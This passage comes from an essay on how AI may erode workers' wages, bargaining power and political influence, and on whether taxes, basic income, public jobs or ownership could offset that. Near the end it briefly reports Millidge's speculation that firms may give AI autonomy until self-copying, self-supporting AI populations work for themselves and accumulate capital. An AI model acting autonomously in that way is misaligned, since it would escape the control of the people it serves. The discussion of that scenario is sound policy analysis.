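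Their finding is compatible with the Stanford one because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample. About 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, so an 11 percent fall in employment there removes about 6 percent of the age group's jobs. That is about half a percent of jobs in the whole workforce, too little to stand out in a national count. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that total employment in their sample rose by 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

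The labor share of American business was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026. It has fallen faster than job losses on this scale could explain, and none of these studies attributes any part of the fall to AI. Crane and Soto's figure for programmers, half a million jobs, gives a rough upper limit on how much those losses could have lowered the labor share. Half a million jobs are about 0.3 percent of all American jobs. If each had paid twice the average wage and nobody had found other work, total pay would be about 0.6 percent lower and the labor share about 0.3 points lower. Over the last year alone, hourly pay lagged behind output per hour by about 1.1 percent, which lowered the labor share by about 0.6 points.

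So three years of missing programming jobs would account for at most about half of one year's decline. The calculation leaves out people who keep their jobs at lower pay and industries where AI has raised output without raising pay.

### Workers who keep their jobs

If AI mainly weakens workers in their current jobs, pay in exposed jobs should fall behind pay in other jobs. So far it has done so only slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations at any age. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay after inflation grew more slowly in exposed jobs. This result fits the ethicists' account better than any other in their data, but the differences are small compared with the gap in employment. Among new hires, young people's starting pay had no clear relation to exposure, and older people's rose a little faster in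 exposed jobs.

Base pay is a limited measure because it omits bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the well-paid office jobs most exposed to AI. Employers also rarely cut wages outright, so a weaker bargaining position may take years to show up in pay. Crane and Soto saw no break in coders' average pay either, but they note that an average can hold up simply because firms have stopped hiring beginners, who earn the least.

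One study does find lower pay. Azar and colleagues, as summarized by Lambert and Schindler, used résumés and job advertisements to estimate that wages in exposed American firms fell by 4.5 percent. Starting pay fell by 6.3 percent for junior positions and 5.9 percent for mid-level ones. Remote work may again be part of the explanation. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that the average worker would give up about 8 percent of her wages for the option of working from home, so a firm that began to offer it could pay newcomers less without having gained any power over them.

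By contrast, the strongest study from outside the United States found little effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, Lambert and Schindler report. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers about their use of AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Their data are better than most in that they show who used AI, so the study didn't have to infer it from job titles. But Denmark has strong unions and two years is a short time, so the result may not hold elsewhere or over a longer period.

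Comparing people or firms that use AI with those that don't raises a deeper problem, since AI may affect both groups. In the wage example, a machine that the employer never bought cut the worker's pay to 17.5. If a neighboring employer did buy the machine and kept one worker on at 17.5 to check its output, a comparison would show no difference in pay, though both workers would have lost 10 an hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn more generally that firms may act in anticipation of AI and that adopters affect the market for everyone else. Leduc and Liu model the effect of the threat itself, and Byambasuren estimates it in Germany, but both study robots.

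Payroll records also don't show how hard people work or how closely they are supervised. An employer can use software to set the pace of work, as Sama's clients did with the 50-second limit on moderators' decisions, without changing wages. Outside data work, the ethicists' case on this point therefore depends on testimony and case studies, which show that such practices exist but not how common they are.

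Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that bars studios from requiring a writer to use AI and obliges them to disclose when material they give a writer was AI-generated. Clauses like these make it harder for the price of a machine to cap a writer's pay, as it does in the wage example. They protect the writers covered by the contract for as long as the studios need those writers. The strike also shows that people with leverage can use it to win rules while they still have it. Nobody can say how much these rules have been worth, because there is no comparable group of writers without a contract.

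### What the findings fit, and what would decide the matter

The evidence so far best fits the task models. They predict job losses where AI takes over tasks and gains where it helps workers, and the ADP data show this pattern when broken down by type of use. The models can also explain why beginners suffer first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for knowledge people learn from books and complements what they learn by doing, and beginners have mostly book knowledge. The ethicists' prediction of lower pay for people who keep their jobs has weak support, from the slower raises of people who stayed and from Azar and colleagues. This prediction has also been tested less well, because the data on pay and working conditions are poorer than the data on jobs.

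The gradual disempowerment thesis predicts little for these years that the task models don't. Its additional claims concern systems that could do nearly all work, including running firms, and no data from 2026 can test them. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages rose for a long time before they collapsed, so the steady pay of experienced workers today is consistent with either a future collapse or none. Extrapolating the 19 percent gap wouldn't settle the question either, because it describes beginners in certain occupations, and the comparison would change if a machine could replace their managers.

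Over the next few years, some patterns would be more telling than others.

| Account | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Task models | The gap spreads to experienced workers, and the labor share falls most in industries that automate most | Jobs that AI automates keep pace with others, although firms use it more and more |
| Ethicists | Pay and conditions worsen for people who keep exposed jobs, mainly where unions are weak and employers few | Pay in exposed jobs changes by the same amount whatever the unions and however many employers compete |
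| Alignment researchers | Losses reach managers and officials, and new kinds of work for people fail to appear | Firms in which people keep the important decisions hold their own against those that hand them to AI |

If remote work is the main cause, junior hiring should recover in firms that bring staff back to the office or learn to train people at a distance, and should hold up among tellers and receptionists. If AI is the main cause, hiring of beginners in those jobs should keep falling wherever people work.

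The ADP records can't yet settle this, because the firms are anonymous and researchers can't match them to data on which firms have adopted AI. The main comparison also leaves out firms founded since 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention evidence that startups built around AI are smaller and employ more senior people. If such firms grow at the expense of older ones, a study that follows the same employers year after year will miss some of the displacement, as well as any new jobs the startups create.

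## Whether political power depends on economic usefulness

People who lost their jobs to AI could still vote to tax its owners. According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, their votes would count for less and less, because governments listen to citizens largely out of need for their work, taxes and obedience. Every state so far has needed at least one of these, so nobody can test the claim directly. The closest evidence comes from rulers' past reasons for sharing power, from states that live on oil revenue, and from the influence of people who don't work or can't strike.

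### When a revolt is worth its cost

Economists have a formal account of why rulers make concessions to people they could ignore. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), describe a society ruled by a small, rich elite, where the poorer majority has no vote. In their simplest model, a revolt always succeeds but destroys part of what the economy can produce. The majority then shares what remains, and the rich get nothing.

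Citizens therefore gain from a revolt only if the rich hold a larger share of income than the revolt would destroy. Suppose the economy produces 100 units, the rich hold 60 of them and a revolt would destroy 50. The citizens have 40 units now and would have 50 afterward, so their threat to revolt is credible and the rich have a reason to make concessions. Now suppose automated policing raises the loss to 80 units, while the rich increase their holding to 70. The citizens have only 30 units, but a revolt would leave them with 20, so their threat is no longer credible.

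Acemoglu and Robinson were not writing about AI, so applying their condition to it is an illustration, and nobody has measured these shares for a real country. The illustration can also give the opposite result. In the earlier example from Restrepo's model, people earned about 4 percent of what the economy produced, and at that level of inequality even a very destructive revolt would leave them better off.

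| Illustrative case | Share the rich hold | Share a revolt destroys | Citizens' income now | Citizens' income after a revolt | Credible threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policing | 0.6 | 0.5 | 40 | 50 | Yes |
| Automated policing | 0.7 | 0.8 | 30 | 20 | No |
| Automated policing and almost no human work | 0.96 | 0.8 | 4 | 20 | Yes |

In the last case, policing would have to raise the loss above 0.96 to remove the threat. The loss would depend largely on who could run the machines after a revolt. It could be small if the machines worked equally well for whoever controlled the building, but citizens might win almost nothing if the owners could disable their data centers before leaving.

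Even a revolt that would benefit the citizens as a group may never start. Someone who stays at home gets the same share of the 50 units as someone who risks prison, so everyone would rather let others do the fighting. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how real movements have dealt with this. The Viet Minh, who led the Vietnamese revolution, pursued small local goals village by village and gave peasants immediate benefits, such as land, for taking part.

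Acemoglu and Robinson's model loosely treats difficulty in organizing as if it were a larger loss. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, criticizes them for focusing on inequality and assuming that a group will do what is good for it. His objection is especially relevant to AI, because extreme inequality doesn't help citizens who can't organize, and software that reads messages and recognizes faces could identify organizers before they had gathered anyone.

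### Why rulers gave people the vote

The rich could try to calm the citizens with money, but the citizens would have to believe that the payments would continue. In Acemoglu and Robinson's fuller model, citizens can threaten a revolt only at certain times, such as during a war or after a harvest failure. When the danger passes, the rich have no reason to keep paying.

Suppose the rich again hold 60 of 100 units, a revolt would destroy half of the total, a revolt is possible every other year on average, and taxes can transfer at most 15 units a year. If the rich pay only in dangerous years, citizens can expect an average of 47.5 units a year, made up of their own 40 plus 7.5 in transfers. They could have 50 by revolting, so patient citizens revolt. If the rich grant citizens the vote, citizens can take the 15 units every year and have 55. The rich then keep 45 rather than lose everything.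 On this account, elites grant the vote because it is a promise harder to take back than a payment.

The rich can also use force. In this example, repression is cheaper for them than extending the vote if it costs less than half their income in each dangerous year. If drones and surveillance software cut that cost from 60 percent of their income to 20 percent, they would repress people instead of giving them the vote.

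In his MIT lecture *Institutional Change and Democratization*, Acemoglu (2019) explains why the model produces democracy only at middling levels of inequality. When inequality is low, citizens have too little to gain from a revolt. When it is very high, voters would redistribute so much that the rich prefer to fight.

Economic usefulness plays only an indirect part in this account. Citizens have power because they can do damage, through riots and demonstrations as well as strikes. Their usefulness also matters to repression, since a ruler who relies on human soldiers has to pay and trust them. The model therefore supports Kulveit and colleagues' worry about automated security forces more directly than their worry about the loss of paid work.

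Acemoglu and Robinson's model also deals more with how countries become democracies than with how they remain democracies. In the basic version, nobody takes the vote back once it is granted. But they also study coups, which they expect to be more likely where inequality is high and the rich own things that are easy to tax, such as land. Data centers, like land, are hard to move, so by analogy their owners might have more reason to undermine a democracy than owners who could take their wealth abroad. In the lecture, Acemoglu leaves open whether the legal right to vote is enough to give citizens power.

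Some historical evidence supports the idea that unrest wins people the vote. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, according to Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015). The economists Aidt and Jensen, whose work Acemoglu discusses in a lecture, examined how the share of European adults who could vote varied with the threat of revolution. They used events in neighboring countries to isolate the threat's effect, because unrest at home may have the same causes as reform. Acemoglu says only that some evidence fits the theory and that "much remains to be done".

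Other scholars attribute the same reforms to conflict within the elite, or to the elite's wish for educated workers. Galor and Moav, for example, suggest that extending the vote was part of a profitable investment in workers' skills. Their explanation would fit the gradual disempowerment thesis best, since an owner of machines would have no reason to make that investment.

### Taxes, armies and schools

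Kulveit and colleagues argue that states became more responsive to citizens because they needed them to pay taxes, fight wars and do skilled work. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the means to wage war.

England fits this well. Charles I ruled for eleven years without Parliament but had to recall it in 1640, when he couldn't pay for a war against the Scots. France fits it badly, because its kings taxed their subjects and fought wars between 1614 and 1789 without calling the Estates General, the national assembly. Tilly also described a different path for states such as Russia, whose rulers took what they needed by force. Rulers' need for money gave leverage mainly to people who could withhold it, such as merchants with wealth that was easy to move, while peasants paid taxes for centuries without gaining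 a say. Tilly's history supports the claim that dependence can give people power, but like the experience of the data workers in Nairobi, it also shows that people can be needed without gaining power.

The link between military service and the vote is also uneven. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, late in a war in which many of its soldiers could not vote. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men under 21 to fight in Vietnam. But Prussia drafted men from 1814 and kept a voting system that favored its richest taxpayers until 1918, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without asking them to fight. Even in the British and American cases, it is hard to tell whether governments were rewarding soldiers or feared large numbers of men who knew how to use weapons.

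The American case also shows that a right can outlast the need that helped to win it. When the draft ended in 1973, 18-year-olds kept the vote. However, the government still had other reasons to care about them, since it wanted them to pay taxes and volunteer for the army.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan on schooling. She found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars but not after wars with other countries. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government expanded it in the rebellious provinces to teach people to obey. This is evidence that states needed obedient citizens, but weak evidence that they needed skilled ones or that depending on citizens made states serve their wishes. A government that could keep order with machines might well lose interest in schools of this kind.

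Kulveit and colleagues also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. Singapore educated its people too, but Acemoglu uses it as an example of a nondemocracy that has lasted without much repression. An educated, productive population may make democracy more likely, but these cases don't show that it is enough.

### Oil and democracy

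Oil-rich rentier states come closest to the situation that worries alignment researchers. The political scientist Michael Ross started the modern statistical debate in 2001 with a comparison of 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries exporting more oil tended to be more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East.

A comparison between countries can mislead, however, because they may have differed before anyone found oil. Suppose a country with oil scores 2 on a ten-point scale of democracy and a country without it scores 8. If the first country also scored 2 before anyone found oil there, oil may have changed nothing, and something older, such as its colonial history, may explain the 6-point gap.

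Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over long periods, using data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to depend more on natural resources, and that their transitions to democracy were no less complete. The 2011 published version identifies unobserved, lasting differences between countries as the most serious source of error in earlier studies.

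Ross and the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen reexamined Haber and Menaldo's analysis in *The Big Oil Change*, a 2012 draft, and published their results in 2014. They concluded that oil was associated with less democracy in the same data, but only from the 1970s, when many governments nationalized their oil industries and took control of the income. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit in many countries. An average over two centuries consists mostly of years in which rulers had little oil money to spend, so it can hide a strong effect in the later decades.

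Later research has given Andersen and Ross some support. Their result holds up when researchers estimate missing figures statistically. It also agrees with research that uses natural disasters elsewhere, which can change the oil price for reasons unrelated to an oil state's politics. Governments with more income from fuel are also more likely to repress their people on a large scale. However, studies of democracy in oil states still give mixed results. In *Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the field, Ross writes of "many unresolved puzzles".

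Latin America is an exception to the general pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbors, and that its dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without. On balance, the evidence suggests that oil income helps autocrats stay in power when they control it themselves, but doesn't show that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

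### Countries that escaped

van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana as countries that have done well out of their resources. Both had elections before they had the money. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a competent and mostly honest bureaucracy, when it discovered oil in the 1960s. Botswana held its first national election in 1965, two years before prospectors found its first big diamond deposit. These are only two countries, and scholars discuss them because they succeeded. But *The Intelligence Curse* also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

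Timing matters for AI because many of the countries building it or using it most are already established democracies. If AI income behaves like oil income, Norway is a better guide than Saudi Arabia to what would happen there. The evidence is less reassuring for a democracy whose courts, elections or press are already deteriorating.

Oil wealth has led to very different results among autocracies. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor when their autocrats came to power in the 1970s, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand births between 1971 and 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

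Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who live on resource income prefer to keep it for themselves and a few allies, and spend it on the population only when they fear revolt. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account better than it fits a simple link between usefulness and good treatment. Neither ruler needed to tax his people, but the sultan of Oman had more reason to fear them, since he had faced an armed rebellion in the south.

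### How far oil resembles AI

The oil evidence is relevant to one part of the alignment researchers' argument, that a government with another source of income has less reason to please taxpayers. Andersen and Ross found that it also matters who receives the income. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so a government may be in roughly the position of an oil state before nationalization, taxing companies that keep most of the profit and decide how to invest it. The danger would then be that the government depends on a few companies, rather than that its ruler has a private fortune.

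Even the richest oil state still needs people, so it can't show what would happen if a government didn't. Oil brings in money but does no work, so rulers need soldiers, police officers, engineers and clerks, many of whom they recruit at home. They also sell the oil to economies that run on human work. AI could replace government workers as well as taxpayers, including in the countries that buy the oil. In this respect, the comparison with oil states probably understates the risk.

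Drago and Laine point to another difference between oil and AI as sources of government income. Oil runs out, so states such as Saudi Arabia are trying to develop other industries, which gives them a reason to want skilled citizens. A government that lived on AI would have no similar reason to prepare for its income to end.

In other ways the analogy may overstate the risk. An oil field is in one place, and whoever holds it controls the income. AI systems can run wherever there are enough chips and electricity, and some developers let anyone download their models. If many people and companies owned capable AI, a ruler would find the income from it harder to seize than the income from an oil field. Drago and Laine expect a few companies and states to control AI, and their argument is much weaker if they are wrong.

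Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large unearned income from oil well. But its government gets most of its income from other sources, including taxes on its citizens' work, so its example leaves open whether a democracy would still listen to people who contributed almost nothing.

### People who vote but don't work

Retired people are the most familiar evidence against the thesis that political power depends on economic usefulness. They can't strike, yet politicians compete for their support because there are many of them and they tend to vote. People whose disabilities keep them from working have the same vote as everyone else. If these groups' influence followed directly from their economic usefulness, governments would have little reason to spend so much on them.

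An alignment researcher can reply that retired people live in states that still need workers. Most workers have older relatives and expect to retire, so they would object if a government abandoned the old. People of working age also count the votes, run the courts and staff the police. Retired people may therefore be protected by workers' leverage, which would disappear if nobody's work were needed.

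This reply is plausible, but it concedes that a person can have political power without being useful, as long as enough other people are. If it is right, the number of people without jobs would matter less to alignment researchers than whether governments still needed people in the posts that keep elections and courts working. A country where half the adults lived on benefits, but people still ran the police and counted the ballots, might be safer than one with full employment and an automated army.

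In the opposite case, the economy needs a group that has no political rights. South Africa's mines, farms and factories relied on Black workers throughout apartheid, but Black South Africans could not vote in a national election until 1994. Their work did eventually give them leverage, and their unions played a critical part in ending apartheid, but it took decades of organizing and resistance to use that leverage successfully.

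### Unions and the erosion of democracy

If economic usefulness protects democracy, unions should be among its strongest defenders, because they can withhold many people's work at once. They were critical to the transitions to democracy in Brazil, Spain, Poland, South Africa, South Korea and Uruguay. In *Labor Unions Are Not the “Bulwark of Democracy”*, Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026) asked whether unions still defend democracy when an elected government weakens courts, elections or civil liberties to stay in office.

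They examined eleven such episodes since 2000, including those in Hungary, Poland, Turkey, India, Brazil and the United States. For each country and year, a group of experts, usually about ten, had already identified the groups that actively opposed the government and those that kept it in power. There was no episode in which a majority of experts named unions as important opponents. In Poland and Mexico, a majority named them as supporters of the government.

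This method is coarse because the experts' category combines unions with urban workers in general, and a low score doesn't mean that unions did nothing or didn't help. But election results also point that way. Across 34 European countries, Ahlquist and Ntounias found no relationship between the strength of unions and the vote for anti-establishment parties. They also count Donald Trump as a candidate hostile to democratic rules. In the 2024 American election, among voters without a college degree who chose a major party, 55 percent of union members voted for him, compared with 54 percent of nonmembers.

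Workers in all these countries were still economically necessary, but this did not lead their unions to defend democracy, which counts against a simple version of the thesis. Ahlquist and Ntounias's explanation is more favorable to it, because they think unions had already lost much of their power to disrupt the economy. Union membership among American private-sector workers fell from about 35 percent in the mid-twentieth century to under 6 percent today, and strikes have become rarer across rich countries.

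Many unions now depend on legal privileges they won when they were stronger, such as having employers collect members' dues. A hostile government can take these away, so union leaders have a reason to accommodate it. Accommodation doesn't always protect them. Germany's main union federation helped save democracy with a general strike in 1920 but declared itself neutral when the Nazis took power in 1933. It even joined their workers' parade, and the next day the Nazis seized its offices and arrested its leaders.

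On this reading, workers lose leverage at work first and political influence later, as the gradual disempowerment thesis would predict. But Ahlquist and Ntounias don't claim that the decline of unions caused democracy to decline. Supply chains, employers' resistance and the shift to services had weakened unions long before modern AI, so they might have failed even without automation.

A union with leverage can still organize political resistance quickly, as one did in South Korea. In December 2024 Yoon Suk Yeol, then the president, declared martial law, and within hours the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions was working with political parties and civic groups to organize a general strike. Yoon's attempt to impose martial law failed. The confederation doesn't represent an especially large share of workers, but it has deep roots in key industries and a tradition of independence from the state.

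The threat in Korea was also sudden and obvious. Ahlquist and Ntounias suggest that unions may mobilize more easily against an open coup than against slow erosion, in which each step is legal and few people agree on when to act. This is a problem for Davidson's argument that a gradual loss of power would be easier to stop because people would have time to respond. In several of these eleven countries, people had years to respond, but the organizations best placed to call a strike either did little or supported the government.

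## Whether transfers or ownership can replace lost bargaining power

A government can tax the owners of machines and give the money to people who lost wages to the machines. People who explain the loss of leverage in the same way should expect the same remedies to work, so their views on this one help show how far they agree.

Suppose an economy's output rises from 100 to 120 units while the labor share falls from 60 to 30 percent. Labor income drops from 60 to 36, and other income, mostly from capital, rises from 40 to 84. A tax of about 29 percent on that other income raises 24, enough to bring workers back to 60. The owners of capital keep 60, up from 40. If the tax doesn't discourage production, nobody has to end up poorer.

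But the workers used to earn all 60 units and could withhold their work. Now they earn only 36, and the other 24 come from a tax that the government collects and pays out. If a later government halved the payment, they would lose a fifth of their income. Few economists, ethicists or alignment researchers would dispute that the transfer can restore income, but they disagree about whether workers could keep it without the leverage they have lost.

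### Paying the people who lose

The money for transfers could come from workers who gain from AI instead of from owners of capital. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises the pay of some workers and lowers the pay of others whom it can replace. Total output grows, so a tax on the first group can leave both better off. Suppose AI raises one worker's pay from 60 to 90 and lowers another's from 40 to 30. A 20 percent tax on the first worker raises 18 for the second, leaving them with 72 and 48, the same ratio as before. If AI improves until their wages are 130 and 20, keeping that ratio takes a tax of about 31 percent. The tax has to keep rising as the wage gap widens, and it falls on the workers whom employers still need, who are in the best position to resist it.

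With a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, the government doesn't have to work out who lost a job to AI. But the payment has to grow with the economy, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out. A fixed payment of 10 falls from a tenth of income to a hundredth when income rises from 100 to 1,000.

Basic income does not change firms' incentive to replace workers, according to *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). When a firm automates a task, it saves on wages, but the dismissed worker then buys less from every firm. Suppose automating a task saves the firm 5 and costs all firms together 4 in lost sales. With ten equal firms, the one that automates loses only 0.4 in sales, so it gains 4.6 while firms as a group gain 1. Firms therefore automate more than is best for them as a group. A basic income raises every firm's sales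 but changes neither the wages saved nor the sales lost when a task is automated. A tax of 3.6 on each automated task would make the firm bear the whole loss. Wage insurance, which replaces part of a dismissed worker's pay, would also help, because the worker would cut her spending by less.

### Taxing and sharing capital

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to make inequality grow without limit unless governments redistribute capital itself. Until now, building more machines has raised wages, because extra machines are of little use without people to work them and employers have had to compete for workers. If machines no longer need people, that check on inequality disappears. Income then depends on what people own, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth. Many others have most of theirs in a house, which would gain little from automation.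 Rich people also save more and can invest in fast-growing private companies that are closed to small savers.

Their main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital. They would tax large inheritances most and subsidize small ones. They think people save more for themselves than for their heirs, so taxing inheritances would discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would. They would also make it easier for small investors to pool their money, and push fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public.

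Capital can move abroad, however, and automation would make it move faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and she puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country takes about a decade to hold twice as much of it. If capital earns 100 percent, this takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax needs international agreement, which they expect to be very hard to reach. Land and other natural resources can't move, but they earn at most about 5 percent of income. In the opening example, taxing all of that away would raise 6 of the 24 units that workers need.

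According to Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, the economist Tom Holden argues that only inequality in what people consume matters. He would tax consumption instead of capital, because taxing capital slows investment. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally to everyone, would distort saving less, but they reject it as a complete solution because capital would still end up in a few hands. Holden's approach is therefore better if the only goal is to guarantee a good income, but the fear that wealth turns into political power is a reason to accept slower growth from taxing capital.

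Mowshowitz would not mind if other people owned galaxies, provided everyone lived well and politics stayed stable. He doubts the tax would ever be needed in the form Trammell and Patel imagine, because he sees no reason people would still own the capital. If AI systems could hold property, the ones people instructed to earn the highest returns would soon own most of it.

Trammell and Patel consider whether voters could still impose the tax. While democracy lasts, they expect redistribution to get easier, since governments would no longer need to reward hard work and most people think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. They also argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that destructive power might stay widespread. Kulveit, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that people's share of useful capacity for violence would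 also fall toward zero, so their threats would stop working. Trammell and Patel compare the loss of economic leverage with the decline of physical work, after which people who wanted to stay fit had to start going to the gym. The analogy is reasonable as far as it goes, but they suggest no institution that would give ordinary people destructive power without also letting them blackmail everyone else.

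### The proposals of 2026

A token tax is a charge on the use of AI. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes, and developers usually bill by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, would add a percentage to that bill, so at a rate of 10 percent a developer that charged $1 would owe 10 cents. The cloud company that runs the model would check the count and report it to the government. If it couldn't verify the count, it would apply an average for that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine the system itself. The country where people use the AI would collect the money, so Kenya would get revenue from AI use there even though the developers are elsewhere.

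Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging businesses from investing. In the earlier wage example, a machine that cost 20 an hour held a worker's pay down to 17.5. If her employer had to pay a 10 percent tax on the machine, its cost would rise to 22 and her pay to 18.5. Because businesses would be exempt, her pay would stay at 17.5. The tax would raise money for her without improving her bargaining position.

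Representative Greg Casar wants to spend the revenue from a token tax on public jobs, modeled on the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s, according to Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*. He argues that revenue would rise with AI use even if AI companies were not yet profitable. Public jobs would also strengthen workers' leverage in a way that basic income does not. If the worker in the example could get a public job at 18 an hour, her fallback would rise from 15 to 18 and her wage from 17.5 to 19. A basic income would leave her wage at 17.5, because she would receive it whether or not she took the job, though it might let her hold out longer.

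Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make companies with AI or data center business and at least $200 million in annual receipts issue new shares until the government owned half of each company. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value to everyone in the country each year, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). The "month" in that headline appears to be a mistake. Five percent of the $7 trillion that Sanders expects the fund to hold is $350 billion, or about $1,000 a year for each American. A worker on $50,000 who lost 40 percent of her pay, as in the opening example, would receive that $1,000 against a loss of $20,000. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, expects it to lower the value of the companies and therefore the payments.

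The bill does address leverage, because a public commission would vote the government's shares and appoint members to the companies' boards. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also proposed a public wealth fund, which Jacobs, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, describes as giving citizens a financial stake in growth. The same distinction, between a dividend and a vote, separates Holden from Trammell and Patel.

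Taxes on data centers have the best prospects of the American proposals, partly because voters blame data centers for high electricity bills. Senator Ron Wyden has drafted a tax on their receipts, and Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a rate of 10 percent, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Wyden will chair the Senate's tax committee. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority, although President Trump could still veto one. The law firm Akin, whose clients would pay, thinks smaller changes are more likely than Wyden's full package (*Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think*, 2026). One such change, ending an immediate write-off for AI data centers, would raise an estimated $29.9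 billion over ten years. That is less than $10 a year per American, so these taxes could help with power bills but not replace many wages.

### Dependence on the state

Redistribution might protect people's income while weakening them politically. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would already need its citizens less. If citizens whom the economy no longer needed also relied entirely on the state for income, the state could threaten to stop paying them.

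Nikola Jurkovic, another critic whom Mowshowitz cites, calls payments to people with neither useful work nor capital a form of charity. Defenders of redistribution can answer that citizens who vote for it use the law to take what they are owed rather than receive charity, just as retired people do when they vote to protect their pensions. This answer is convincing as long as votes decide what governments do. We can't tell from oil-rich democracies whether votes would still do so once people's work was no longer needed, because those countries still need it.

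The form of the payment may also matter. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, citizens preferred the vote to payments because the vote was harder to take back. By the same reasoning, individually owned shares would be safer than a yearly payment that the legislature has to renew, and a fund with its own board would be somewhere in between.

### Ownership without control

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that people would stay in charge even if their ownership were secure. He compares humanity with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

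Landowners' farmland earned far less than factories and railways. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so landowners had little chance to buy in. Investors today have a similar problem, because an index fund holds established companies and misses most startups. Shareholders also know much less than managers about what a firm is doing, and Millidge expects that gap to widen if AI systems run the firms.

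Even small losses of share compound as capital turns over. If newcomers take 1 percent of the old owners' share in each round of turnover, the old owners still hold about 90 percent after ten rounds. If newcomers take half each time, which is closer to Millidge's estimate for past economies, the old owners are left with about 0.1 percent. Faster growth shortens the rounds, so owners could become much richer while their share of the economy shrank to almost nothing.

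Like the English kings, however, the aristocrats lost their power to other people. Humanity as a whole would lose its share only if AI systems kept what they earned, and Millidge sees little economic reason to build systems that work for themselves. He worries more that firms will gradually give AI more autonomy until it does work for itself. He proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without people. Until such populations emerge, he expects most people to live better than they do now, partly because welfare states would share out some of the surplus.

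*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also accepts that people could be comfortable, but objects to a society in which a fixed ruling caste has fewer reasons to care about everyone else. Millidge and this essay therefore agree with most economists about income, and their objections are about who makes decisions.

### Keeping people necessary

Steering AI toward helping workers, as "We Must Act Now" proposes, would protect the source of their leverage. Irwin and colleagues summarize an argument by Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson that technology brings broad prosperity only if it raises what an additional worker contributes and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share. Power looms made the British textile industry more productive, but hand-weavers lacked bargaining power, and their wages stagnated. On this view, workers need both steering and bargaining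 rights.

Tax law is one way to steer automation. Warren calls the American system "effectively a tax penalty for hiring human beings", because firms pay payroll tax on staff and get tax breaks for equipment. Faivre and Cen cite a study suggesting that South Korea's "robot tax", a change to its tax credit for investment in automation, may be a cost-effective way to create jobs. Trammell and Patel call any attempt to keep labor permanently necessary "hopeless", and they are probably right if machines eventually do everything for a fraction of the cost. But even temporary steering would be useful, because it would give workers more years to win rules and ownership.

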